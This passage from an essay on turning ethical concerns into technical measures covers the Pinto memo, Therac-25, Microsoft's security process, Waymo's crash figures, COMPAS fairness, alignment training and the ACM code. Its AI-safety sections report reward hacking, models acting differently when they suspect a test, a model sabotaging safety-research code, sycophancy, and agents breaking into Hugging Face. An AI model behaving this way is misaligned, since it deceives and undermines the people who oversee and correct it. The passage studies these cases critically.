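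| Serious burn injuries prevented | 180 | $67,000 | $12.1 million |
| Burned vehicles prevented | 2,100 | $700 | $1.5 million |
| **Benefits** | | | **$49.5 million** |
| Cars modified | 11 million | $11 | $121.0 million |
| Light trucks modified | 1.5 million | $11 | $16.5 million |
| **Costs** | | | **$137.5 million** |

The memo put the cost at $137 million. The sum became famous as proof that Ford chose to let Pinto owners burn because paying for their deaths was cheaper than spending $11 a car.

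The law professor Gary Schwartz corrected this story in *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991). Ford had prepared the memo for the federal regulator, which was considering a rule on fuel leaks. The memo concerned cars that roll over, not cars hit from behind, as the heading in Mother Jones also shows. The 12.5 million vehicles were a year's sales for the whole American industry. The $200,000 was the regulator's own estimate of what a death cost society, not Ford's estimate of what it would pay in court. The memo dates from 1973, about three years after the Pinto went on sale, so it cannot explain the original design.

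Schwartz did not clear Ford, which had known of ways to protect the Pinto's tank and had rejected them, partly to save money. But the notorious calculation was ordinary regulatory analysis, and there is a good case for such analysis. A regulator cannot require every possible safety feature, and the same $137 million might save more lives if a country spent it on something else. Regulators who refuse to put a price on a life still have to make that choice, just as a driverless car's designers have to decide how heavily to weigh a collision with a pedestrian.

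The result depended on the dollar value the memo placed on a death. At about $690,000, with everything else unchanged, the benefits would have equalled the costs. The US transport department now uses a figure of more than $13 million, which is over twice that break-even value after adjusting for inflation. Leaks and fires are also only a proxy for deaths. The fuel-system standard that later applied to American cars reduced fires in crashes, but it is uncertain whether it reduced deaths.

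In a sum over 12.5 million vehicles, every death counts as equally acceptable if preventing it costs too much, whatever price is used. The sum omits whether buyers knew about the danger and whether a manufacturer that has found a weakness in its own car owes them something more. A memo about a general rule could reasonably leave these questions out, but anyone deciding what to do about the Pinto could not reasonably ignore them.

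### The recall coordinator

Dennis Gioia faced that decision. He had criticised corporate conduct in his business school classes, and he joined Ford in 1972 hoping to change the industry from inside. A year later he was coordinating the company's recalls. Gioia (2013), in *Pinto Fires and Personal Ethics*, an essay that first appeared in 1992, tries to explain why he saw no ethical question in the Pinto. (The essay repeats the popular story about the memo, so it is a better guide to the recall office than to the car's design.)

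Gioia oversaw about 100 recall campaigns, more than half of them about safety. To get through the incoming reports, he flagged a case only if failures were frequent or had a cause he could trace. A few reports described Pintos "lighting up" after slow rear-end crashes, but they met neither condition. One came with photographs of a burned-out car in which several people had died, and he filed it with the rest.

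Later Gioia saw a burned Pinto at a company depot and was revolted. He took the case to his colleagues, who wondered why he had bothered. Everyone, including Gioia, voted against a recall. The office then learned of crash tests from before the car's launch, in which 8 of 11 cars had suffered potentially catastrophic tank ruptures. The other three had all been modified to protect the tank. Gioia's group compared the Pinto with rival small cars, found that it was the worst but not by much, and again voted against a recall.

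Each of these criteria was sensible for an office with a hundred other cases, but together they made this defect very hard to catch. The fires were rare, nobody would trace their cause without first treating them as a problem, and a weakness shared by the whole industry looks acceptable when a car is compared with its rivals. The language also discouraged concern, since Ford's lawyers had banned the word "problem" in public documents and preferred "condition".

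Gioia calls such routines "scripts". They let an experienced person recognise a familiar situation and act without thinking it through, and his included no step for considering ethics. He had also learned to suppress his emotions, because early in the job he sometimes lay awake worrying that he had missed something.

Gioia drove a Pinto and sold it to his sister, which supports this account, since he would hardly have done that if he had thought it a firetrap. But he was explaining his own conduct some twenty years later, and inattention is easier to admit than cowardice. He acknowledges that the analysis may look self-serving and lists less flattering possibilities, including that he gave in to protect a good job. His story also doesn't fit the account perfectly, because the burned car did get his attention, and he dropped the matter only after a meeting in which the criteria outweighed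 what he had felt.

In 1978, after the regulator declared the Pinto defective, Ford recalled the 1971–1976 models. Gioia had left the company in 1975. For years he still thought he had made the right decision, but he now believes he should have done everything he could to get the cars off the road.

### Therac-25 and the risk nobody counted

The Therac-25, a Canadian radiation therapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987, came with impressive safety figures. Leveson and Turner (1993) reconstructed the case from lawsuits and government files in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*. An earlier model, the Therac-20, had independent circuits and mechanical locks that stopped the beam if anything was out of place. The manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), left many of these out of the Therac-25 and relied on software written by a single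 programmer.

AECL's 1983 safety analysis assumed that testing had reduced programming errors, and it excluded any that remained. It put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at 1 in 100 billion, without giving a reason. The company's quality manager later told users that the software had been tested for 2,700 hours. When they questioned him, he said he meant 2,700 hours of use.

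In July 1985 a patient in Hamilton, Ontario, received an estimated 13,000 to 17,000 rads, when a typical dose is about 200. AECL could not reproduce the fault. It suspected a switch, redesigned that part of the machine, and told hospitals that the new version was safer by "at least five orders of magnitude", or 100,000 times. That December a woman in Yakima, Washington, developed a striped burn on her hip. The staff X-rayed her heating pad to see if its wires matched the stripes, but they ruled out the machine, partly because of AECL's figure.

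The cause was found after an accident in Tyler, Texas, in March 1986. An operator typed "x" for X-rays instead of "e" for electrons and quickly corrected it. The software could miss a correction made during the eight seconds or so that the machine took to set its magnets. It then moved a metal filter out of the beam for electron treatment but kept the settings for X-rays. X-ray treatment needs a beam current about 100 times stronger than electron treatment, because the filter absorbs most of the beam. The screen displayed "Malfunction 54", which the manual did not explain, and indicated that the patient had received too little radiation. The operator pressed the key to continue. The patient had been due 180 rads, and later simulations suggested that he received between 16,500 and 25,000.

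AECL's engineers could not reproduce this fault either, and told the hospital that an overdose was impossible. Three weeks later another patient received an overdose. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, then worked with the operator until they could produce the error at will by typing fast. Both patients died of their injuries.

The Therac-20 contained the same programming error, but its hardware stopped the beam, so the error only blew fuses, usually when a new class of students was learning to use the machine. Leveson and Turner conclude that safety is a property of the whole system, not just its software. AECL had fixed the Therac-25's faults one at a time, and each repair left the machine dependent on software that could fail in some other way. The final corrections in 1987 included an independent hardware shutdown, so that one software error could no longer cause a massive overdose.

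AECL's mistake was to calculate the risk from the parts it knew how to measure and then present the result as the risk from the whole machine. Meanwhile, patients had been giving accurate reports. In the first accident, in Georgia, a woman told the technician, "You burned me", and the technician replied that this was impossible.

### Microsoft counts its flaws

Microsoft faced a different complaint, that its careless programming left customers open to attack. In 2001 a worm called Code Red infected about 359,000 computers in less than 14 hours through a flaw in the company's web server. On 15 January 2002 Bill Gates sent staff a memo on "trustworthy computing". He named availability, security and privacy as goals, and told them to choose security over new features when the two conflicted.

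Microsoft then paused work on its next server system for about two months while some 8,500 people took training and reviewed code. This was expensive, so Microsoft was acting on the concern as well as reframing it. The company turned the exercise into a permanent process, the Security Development Lifecycle, and made it compulsory in 2004 for products at serious risk of attack. Designers list the ways an attacker could abuse each part of a program, automated tools search the code for known mistakes, and testers feed the program large amounts of malformed input. A separate security team reviews the product before release.

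One common mistake is to copy input without checking its length. If a program sets aside space for a 16-letter name and someone sends 200 letters, the surplus overwrites neighbouring memory, and a skilled attacker can choose letters that give them control of the computer. The lifecycle bans the copying commands that don't check length, which turns the duty not to endanger customers into a rule that a tool can enforce overnight.

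Reported flaws did become less common in some products. By Microsoft's count, researchers disclosed 119 vulnerabilities in Windows XP in its first year and 66 in its successor, Windows Vista, in the same period. For the database program SQL Server, the count for the first three years fell from 34 for the 2000 version to 3 for the 2005 version. These comparisons are encouraging but not conclusive, because the number of known flaws depends on how hard people look for them and the products differed in many other ways. The 2002 review had also missed the flaw that the Blaster worm exploited a year later.

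The process was better at catching memory errors than at removing their cause. In 2019 Microsoft reported that such errors still made up about 70% of the vulnerabilities it fixed each year, much as they had in 2006. Google reduced memory errors' share of Android's vulnerabilities from 76% in 2019 to 24% in 2024 by writing new code in programming languages that prevent most of these errors.

In 2023 Chinese hackers used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read the email of senior US officials. A federal review board found the company's security culture inadequate, and in May 2024 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told staff to put security above other priorities, as Gates had done 22 years earlier. Microsoft had kept its process for writing secure code, but that process could not by itself ensure that the company guarded its keys or gave up revenue to be safer.

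### What Waymo's crash rate leaves out

Driverless cars can now be judged by how often they crash, which ordinary people care about much more than hazard ratings or answers to the trolley problem. By Waymo's figures, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026.

| Outcome | Waymo, crashes per million miles | Human drivers, crashes per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
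| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

Waymo calculated the crash rates for human drivers from police reports in the same areas and gave more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It also raised the human injury rate, because the police never hear about an estimated 32% of injury crashes. Without that adjustment, the reduction would still be about 74%. The figures include crashes that were not Waymo's fault and injuries to anyone involved. Injury crashes with pedestrians were 93% lower, so protecting passengers does not seem to have put pedestrians at greater risk.

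This is strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people on city streets than human drivers do. It does not show that they are safer than a sober, attentive driver, since the human average includes drunk and distracted ones. It also can't yet show how they compare on deaths alone. US roads see roughly one death per 80 million miles, so human drivers would be expected to cause only three or four deaths over this distance. Analysts have also pointed out that the cars are restricted to urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026).

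The analysis leaves out freeways, where Waymo had driven too few miles for a useful comparison. In November 2026 California barred Waymo from freeways. Three of its cars had driven into an active construction closure on US 101 on 5 November, according to the Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Another had tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. Paoletto's *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026) reports that the state's motor vehicle department found "recurring incursions" into construction zones despite corrective measures.

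Waymo replied that the US 101 incident had caused no collision or injury, but it also suspended freeway rides in its other markets. Potter writes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that safety problems had now halted the company's California freeway rides twice that year.

The ban is consistent with the crash figures. A car that drives past a road crew without touching anyone doesn't add to the crash rate, even on a road that the analysis covers. Waymo also omits crashes in which nothing touched its own car, such as when another driver swerves around it and hits someone else. This is reasonable because police statistics don't count untouched vehicles either, but it excludes some of the harm an oddly behaving car could cause.

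A clean injury record is weak evidence about rare and deadly events. If one closure incursion in 500 killed a worker (an invented number), a company could have 100 incursions and still have an 82% chance of killing nobody. Driverless cars also share their software, so if one makes a mistake in an unfamiliar layout of cones, others are likely to repeat it. Three cars entered the same closure on US 101. Shared software also means that a good repair reaches the whole fleet, but Waymo's earlier corrections had evidently not worked well enough.

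Before each release, Waymo judges whether its cars are safe enough by making a "safety case", a structured argument backed by test results. It does not claim that its crash record settles the question. The incursions therefore cast more doubt on its safety case for freeways than on its crash record in cities.

If Waymo's cars are as safe on freeways as on city streets, the ban will cause more injuries by moving their passengers into human-driven cars, but nobody has enough freeway data to know whether they are. Counting how many times the cars drive into closures per million miles would fill part of the gap. An acceptable rate would still be hard to set, because there is no comparable count for human drivers, who also drive into work zones and sometimes kill the people in them.

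## Technical reframing in machine learning: fairness measures and alignment training

Discrimination by a computer program is harder to count than car crashes. Waymo and its critics agree on what a crash is, but people mean several different things by discrimination. In 2016 two of those meanings conflicted in a dispute over software used in American courts, and researchers responded with formal definitions of fairness and theorems about them. At about the same time, concern about powerful AI was becoming a technical research programme, part of which is now a routine step in building chatbots.

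### Two ways for a risk score to be fair

COMPAS is a program that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. Courts use such scores when deciding, for example, whether to release someone before trial. ProPublica's *Machine Bias*, published in 2016, compared the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their records over the next two years. ProPublica counted a score of 5 or more as high risk, and 61% of the defendants in that group were arrested again. The program was wrong about Black and white defendants at roughly the same rate, but in different ways. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the figures for 7,214 defendants. Among those who did not reoffend, COMPAS labelled 44.9% of Black defendants and 23.5% of white defendants high risk. Among those who did reoffend, it labelled 28.0% of Black defendants and 47.7% of white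 defendants low risk.

Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high-risk label meant the same thing for both races, since similar shares of Black and white defendants with that label went on to reoffend. Flores and colleagues argued in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses* that ProPublica had used faulty statistics and had not shown any racial bias. *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) found that ProPublica had mistakenly included too many reoffenders in its dataset, which raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. But correcting this hardly changed the error rates on which ProPublica had based its accusation of bias.

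Northpointe and ProPublica were answering different questions. A judge who sees a high-risk label wants to know how likely the defendant is to reoffend. A defendant who is not going to reoffend wants to know how likely the program is to label him high risk anyway. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed why a program can rarely treat two groups equally in both respects. Her argument uses four quantities, measured separately for each group:

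- p, the base rate, is the share of the group who reoffend.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of people labelled high risk who reoffend.
- TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of reoffenders whom the program labels high risk.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of people who don't reoffend whom the program labels high risk.

In a group of N people, pN reoffend, and the program correctly labels TPR × pN of them high risk. For each correct label there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Multiplying these gives the number of people wrongly labelled, and dividing by the (1 − p)N people who don't reoffend gives the false positive rate:

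FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

Suppose PPV and TPR are both 0.6 in two groups of 1,000 people, but the base rates are 50% and 20%.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| People who don't | 500 | 800 |
| Correctly labelled high risk | 300 | 120 |
| Wrongly labelled high risk | 200 | 80 |
| False positive rate | 40% | 10% |

A high-risk label is right 60% of the time in both groups, yet someone who won't reoffend is four times as likely to get one in group A as in the other group. The program could lower group A's false positive rate to 10% and keep the label right 60% of the time, but it would then catch only 15% of that group's reoffenders, down from 60%. The conflict disappears if the base rates are equal or if the program never labels anyone high risk by mistake.

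In the Broward County data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. By the equation, that difference alone would make the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. The actual ratio was 1.9, partly because COMPAS scores also correctly identified a larger share of Black reoffenders. Chouldechova found a substantial imbalance even when she used a higher threshold for high risk than ProPublica's, which some critics thought was too low.

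How much the imbalance matters depends on what a court does with the score. Suppose a high-risk label means 12 months in prison and a low-risk label means 2. In the example above, people who would not have reoffended serve 6 months on average in group A and 3 in group B. But if a high-risk label leads to help with housing or addiction, the group with more false positives gets more help. Chouldechova therefore calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one".

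*Fairness in machine learning* (2020) argues on philosophical grounds against using equal false positive rates to measure fairness. Equal rates are not obviously a better goal than labels that mean the same for everyone. One difficulty is that a court that equalised the rates by setting a higher threshold for one group would treat two defendants with the same score differently because of their race.

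### What the criteria leave out

The data measure reoffending by arrests. If the police arrest Black people more readily than white people for the same conduct, part of the difference in base rates reflects policing, and a program that predicts arrests accurately will report that part to the judge as a difference in risk. None of the four quantities can reveal this, because all of them are calculated as if arrest records accurately showed who reoffended.

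*When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) describes a study by Sariola and colleagues, who resampled hiring data to give the groups equal base rates. The result looked fair by the usual measures, but they still found a disparity of about 10% when they used data from audits of employers. Adding more criteria would not close every gap either, because *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) proves that no finite checklist can certify that a model is fair, although approximate fairness is achievable.

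Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) trace such failures to abstraction, the programmer's habit of treating part of a system as a box with inputs and outputs and ignoring everything around it. In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* they argue that whether a decision is fair depends on the surroundings the programmer leaves out, and they name five traps. The table applies these traps to a court's risk score.

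| Trap | Mistake | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Framing | Modelling only part of the system that is supposed to be fair | The scores are fair, but judges override them more often for some defendants than for others |
| Portability | Moving a tool to a setting it was not designed for | A rural county adopts a score based on a city's arrests |
| Formalism | Reducing a contested idea to a formula | Error rates are equal, but defendants can't challenge their scores |
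| Ripple effect | Ignoring how the tool changes the people around it | Judges become stricter because a score gives them cover |
| Solutionism | Assuming that the best remedy is technical | A court refines its score when it could simply detain fewer people |

*Roles for Computing in Social Change* (Abebe, Barocas and colleagues, 2019) acknowledges such criticism but defends formal work. It argues that such work can measure a social problem, make people define it explicitly, show the limits of technical remedies, and draw attention to an old injustice. All four happened in the COMPAS dispute. ProPublica measured a disparity, both sides had to explain what they meant by "fair", and Chouldechova proved that no change to the software could satisfy both definitions. The dispute also drew attention to a choice between kinds of fairness that judges had always faced when predicting who would reoffend,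 although nobody had calculated their false positive rates.

This argument convincingly defends using formal criteria to expose a choice. It is a weaker defence of a company that picks whichever criterion its product already meets and declares the matter settled.

### What machine learning papers said they valued

Machine learning research relies on scores, so a concern restated as a score is easy to publish. In *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (2021), Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues studied the 100 most cited papers from two leading conferences in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. They annotated more than 3,500 sentences for what each paper presented as desirable. Performance appeared in 96% of the papers, the ability to generalise in 89%, quantitative evidence in 85%, efficiency in 84% and novelty in 77%. No paper mentioned justice, autonomy or respect for persons. Some 68% mentioned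 no social need for the work, and 98% mentioned no possible negative effect. The share with an author from a company rose from 24% to 55% over the decade.

These figures describe influential papers from before 2020, not typical ones. Leaving out harm is also less surprising in a paper about a faster training algorithm, which has no particular application, than in one about face recognition. But some of the work in these papers was bound to end up in products, and hardly any of the papers discussed what might go wrong.

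Later studies cover more papers in less depth. *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (Jiang, August and colleagues, 2025) used word lists to search 226,600 abstracts from 2013 to 2022 for ten values. Computer vision papers still emphasised performance, generalisability and novelty. Seven of the ten values became more common in AI abstracts over the decade, but researchers may only have learned to advertise their work more explicitly. Birhane and colleagues had also found that automatic methods overlook values that authors express subtly.

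*Whose Safety?* (2026), by Silva and Serena Oduro, extends the record to 2025. A language model classified 69,290 papers from ten conferences from their titles and abstracts. Papers on AI safety, defined narrowly as work on highly capable systems, rose from 0.5% of the total in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, just ahead of papers on AI ethics, such as those on discrimination and privacy.

| | Safety papers | Ethics papers |
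|---|---|---|
| Use automated metrics | 94% | 69% |
| Include studies of people | 1% | 11% |
| Mention harm to people or social groups | 11% | 78% |

The last row is less damning than it looks, because a paper that mentioned only catastrophic risk did not count as mentioning harm to people, even though a catastrophe would harm a great many. The other rows are more informative, because they suggest that safety researchers rely even more on automatic measurement than ethics researchers do.

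Harm done by safety work itself can go unnoticed. Only 8 of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race, but several papers that Silva classed as ethics found that toxic-language filters and alignment training had harmed racial minorities, especially speakers of African American English. A filter can score well on average while wrongly flagging one group's ordinary speech.

### From superintelligence to a cleaning robot

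Before 2016, most public discussion of losing control of AI concerned hypothetical superintelligent machines. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) described five research problems that machine learning researchers could work on immediately, using an office-cleaning robot as an example. Amodei, Olah and their four co-authors, from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, focused on accidents, meaning harmful behaviour that a system's designers did not intend. They set aside "extreme scenarios", which they thought could lead to imprecise speculation.

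| Research problem | What the robot might do |
|---|---|
| Negative side effects | Knock over a vase because that is the quickest way to clean |
| Reward hacking | Disable its own vision, because it earns a reward when it sees no mess |
| Scalable oversight | Throw out someone's phone, because it can't ask about every object |
| Safe exploration | Try putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet |
| Distributional shift | Use habits learned in an office on a dangerous factory floor |

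A researcher could work on any of these without having an opinion about superintelligence. The list still covered much of the original concern. A robot that blinds itself to earn a reward has the same fault as Stuart Russell's coffee-fetching robot, which disables its off switch. In both cases, the designer set an objective that the machine could satisfy in an unwelcome way.

The paper also shows how hard it is to turn "do no damage" into a formula. A designer could penalise the robot for any change to the room since the start, but the robot would then try to stop other people from changing anything. Another idea is to penalise influence, using a measure from information theory of how much an agent's choices affect what happens next. But a button that cuts the power to a million houses is either pressed or not, so it counts as only one bit of influence under this measure. Amodei and colleagues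 pointed out these flaws themselves and presented the ideas as starting points.

Defining the subject as accidents narrowed it in another way. An accident is a departure from what the designer intended, so the term doesn't cover harm from a system that works as intended. Amodei and colleagues supported work on privacy, fairness and security but left it to others. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) later applied three of the five categories to real cases and looked for aspects of each case that they did not address.

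### Training on people's preferences

Nobody can write a formula for a good answer to an arbitrary question, but people can usually say which of two answers they prefer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a model on such judgements. Researchers first used it to teach simulated robots and programs that played Atari games. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how OpenAI applied it to GPT-3, a language model that had learned to predict the next word of text from the internet. Two of the authors, Paul Christiano and John Schulman, had also worked on "Concrete Problems". The training had three steps:

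1. A team of about 40 contractors wrote good answers to sample requests, and the model learned to imitate them.
2. The contractors ranked several of the model's answers to the same request. A separate program, the reward model, learned to give higher scores to the answers they preferred.
3. The language model wrote new answers, the reward model scored them, and training adjusted the language model to produce answers with higher scores.

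The reward model converts a difference in scores into a probability:

probability that people prefer A to B = 1/(1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Equal scores mean a 50% chance that people prefer A, and a two-point lead for A means about an 88% chance. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the contractors' choices as closely as possible.

OpenAI called the resulting models InstructGPT. Contractors preferred answers from a version with 1.3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. They preferred the full-size InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time. On tasks that required answers based only on a supplied text, InstructGPT added information that was not in the text 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. The final training runs took less than 2% of the computing power that GPT-3 had needed. The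 models got worse at some standard tests, a decline that Ouyang and colleagues call an "alignment tax". The researchers reversed most of the decline by mixing some of the original training text into the new training, and noted that a technique with a high alignment tax might not be adopted.

Companies adopted alignment training because it improved their products and cost little. OpenAI used it for ChatGPT, released in November 2022, and its competitors trained their chatbots in similar ways. Few ideas that came out of an ethical concern have spread so widely or so fast, but the success of alignment training is weak evidence that companies would adopt a safety method that customers did not want.

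The method kept an important part of the original concern, that a system should learn what people want instead of maximising a formula written in advance, though it was less clear which people this meant. Most of the contractors were English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia, and they agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. OpenAI's researchers wrote the contractors' instructions, and OpenAI's customers supplied most of the requests. Ouyang and colleagues say that they aligned the model with these people's preferences, not with human values in general.

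The training also taught InstructGPT to produce answers that the contractors rating it would favor, with some odd results. It sometimes hedged at length over simple questions, and the researchers suspected this was because they had told the contractors to reward humility. It also usually followed harmful instructions. When a user asked for the most biased answer possible, its output was more toxic than GPT-3's. It did no better than GPT-3 on two standard tests of bias.

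The most important omission is the problem of judging systems more capable than their judges. A contractor can tell whether a short summary is accurate, but probably not whether a large program contains a hidden flaw. Training a model on approval does not discourage mistakes that its judges can't see. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their work does not directly face the problems that arise only with superhuman systems.

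### Safety scores that measure ability

Once alignment had become a research field, researchers needed tests to show progress. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) checked whether popular safety tests measured anything apart from a model's general ability. They collected the results of dozens of models on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning, then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of those results that best captured the differences between models. This combination accounted for about 71% of the variation among the 26 chat models and gave each of them an ability score. Finally, they calculated the correlation between each safety test's ranking of the models and the ranking by ability score. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one reverses the other.

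| Safety test | What a high score is meant to show | Correlation with ability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Deciding without discrimination | 0.33 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 0.29 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful conduct in text games | −0.50 |
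| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |

The ability tests correlated with one another at 0.68 on average, so the first three safety tests in the table track general ability at least as closely as ordinary ability tests do. A company could therefore train a bigger model, see its TruthfulQA score rise and announce progress on safety. Ren and colleagues call this "safetywashing", whether or not anyone means to mislead.

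The choice of formula can determine the result. When a well-calibrated model is 70% confident, for example, it is right 70% of the time. Ren and colleagues compared language models on two common measures of calibration. The Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, while the other measure, which isolates the gap between confidence and accuracy, had a correlation of only 0.20.

A test with a high correlation can still be useful, since users benefit from a truthful answer whether it comes from safety research or from a bigger model. But a rising score on such a test is poor evidence that the safety research worked. Ren and colleagues point out that a low correlation doesn't prove a test is good either. The models they tested are now old, and the correlations may have changed. Their most useful result is evidence that some problems, including bias and sycophancy, are unlikely to disappear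 as models improve.

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update within days because the chatbot had become sycophantic, flattering users and endorsing their bad ideas. The company said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened the signal that limited flattery.

### Does the training address the original worry?

Two experiments from 2025 tested alignment training against behaviour closer to loss of control. In September, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a safety organisation, reported on training models to consult written rules against deception before acting. The share of test situations in which OpenAI's o3 model secretly broke rules or withheld information fell from 13% to 0.4%. After the training, the models' written reasoning also included more remarks that they might be in a test. The researchers found that this awareness itself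 reduced the bad behaviour, so some of the improvement might not hold outside tests.

In November, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks and then trained it on tasks that rewarded cheating. The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in ways it had not been trained to. For example, in 12% of trials it tried to sabotage code for safety research. Training it on human preferences in ordinary conversations made it behave well there, but it still misbehaved when it worked on programming tasks as an agent. Training it on a wider variety of situations helped, as did preventing the cheating.

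These results suggest that alignment training works best in situations that resemble the training. That is good enough for most of what customers ask of a chatbot. It is less reassuring about loss of control, which would probably involve unfamiliar situations and actions people could not check. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 came from OpenAI, which had published the InstructGPT method. The method may still be useful, but its widespread adoption has clearly not settled the original concern.

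The best reply is that researchers had to start with a version of the problem they could work on. Ouyang and colleagues argue that training current systems shows what works and what doesn't, whereas earlier alignment research was mostly theory or experiments on small artificial problems. They add that several proposals for supervising superhuman systems build on human feedback. MacDiarmid's experiment supports this reply. In 2016 researchers illustrated reward hacking with a hypothetical cleaning robot, and nine years later they could produce it in a language model, measure its side effects and test remedies.

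Some safety researchers object that training on feedback made chatbots profitable, which sped up the race to build more powerful models, and that it hides a model's faults without removing them. Defenders answer that companies would have found another way to improve their products, and that researchers can still study models that haven't had this training. The disagreement about the race can't be tested, because no one can observe what would have happened without feedback training.

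Researchers seem to have published little on the harder safety problems since starting with a more tractable one, alignment training. Silva counted 398 safety papers from 2020 to 2025 on alignment training, but only 28, or 1.3% of all safety papers, on controlling untrusted models, detecting scheming, testing for dangerous capabilities, or biological risk. The true share of research on these topics is probably higher, because companies and nonprofits publish much of it outside conferences. Another 113 papers dealt with scalable oversight, which is also relevant to loss of control. Even so, the need to start with a tractable problem justifies the early work on human feedback better than it justifies the small share of later published research on harder problems.

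## Codes of ethics, checklists and impact statements

Alignment training spread quickly because it improved products that companies wanted to sell. Addressing most ethical concerns brings no such benefit, so professional societies and research conferences have written rules to try to make practitioners consider them.

A written rule can work in four ways. It can inform people of a duty they didn't know about, or remind them of one they have forgotten under a deadline. It can support someone who objects, because an engineer who refuses to hide a test result can cite the rule instead of her own conscience. It can also deter violations, if people who break it lose something they value.

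### The ACM code

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), an international society for computing professionals, adopted a code of ethics in 1972 and revised it in 1992 and 2018. Under the 2018 version, members should avoid harm, report signs that a system is dangerous and, if their managers do nothing, consider blowing the whistle. They should also take extraordinary care over the risks of machine learning systems.

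These clauses can inform a programmer and support one who objects, but they bind hardly anyone, because the ACM's sanction is to expel members who break the code and programmers don't need to be members to find work. Many have never heard of the code. In a survey of 105 experienced American developers, 51 were familiar with the ACM and 39 knew it had a code (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018, *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*).

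The wording of the ACM's code of ethics has spread beyond the ACM's members. ECML PKDD's *Ethics* (2026), the code of a European machine learning conference, states that it draws on another conference's code, which in turn drew on an adaptation of the ACM's.

McNamara and colleagues also tested whether the code affects decisions. They gave the developers and 63 software engineering students 11 dilemmas, most of them based on questions that programmers had posted on an online forum. Participants imagined that they had just become lead programmer at a company. The researchers told 78 randomly chosen participants that the company's culture was based on the ACM code and showed them a short version of it, with a link to the full text. They told the other 90 only that the company had high ethical standards. In each dilemma, participants chose between two actions or said they were unsure.

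The two groups' answers did not differ significantly on any dilemma, among either students or professionals. The table combines students and professionals for five of the dilemmas.

| Dilemma | Action chosen | With the code | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| An advertiser offers to buy users' data, and refusing may cost jobs | Refuse | 56% | 42% |
| A competitor's website exposes its customers' information | Tell the competitor | 74% | 62% |
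| A product will miss its launch unless software cheats a regulator's test | Don't write the software | 64% | 62% |
| The team has quietly fixed a serious bug in a customer's system | Tell the customer | 47% | 44% |
| A deadline is close, and taking data home would save time | Stay at the office | 87% | 88% |

On nine of the 11 dilemmas, the group with the code chose the arguably more ethical action more often. This doesn't show that the code works, because the same people answered every question and chance could plausibly produce such a pattern. But the null result rules out little either. With 49 professionals in one group and 56 in the other, a test on a single dilemma would reliably detect only a difference of about 27 percentage points or more. A code that changed one decision in ten would be well worth having, but this experiment would probably not have detected the effect.

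The experiment also tested only some of what a code can do. Participants didn't have to notice a problem, because each question described one. They had no manager to argue with, so they couldn't use the code to support an objection, and they faced no penalty for ignoring it. The comparison group had read about high ethical standards, so the experiment measured what the ACM code adds to a general appeal to ethics. It recorded only what participants said they would do.

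The null result is therefore decent evidence that spending a few minutes with the code won't greatly change people's answers, but weak evidence about anything else. Research on codes in other settings is mixed. McNamara and colleagues cite six studies that found fewer unethical decisions when people had a code and two that found no significant effect. They also cite Susan Harrington, who found that codes did little to stop employees from misusing computers, while a tendency to deny responsibility had a larger effect.

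News stories may influence people more. The dilemma about cheating a regulator's test was modelled on Volkswagen's emissions fraud, and 42 of the 105 professionals said they would write the software. Among the students, 19 mentioned the Volkswagen case when asked afterwards whether they had recognised any news stories. None of those 19 would have written the software, compared with 12 of the other 44 students. But the students who recognised the case may already have cared more about ethics.

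### A licence that few engineers wanted

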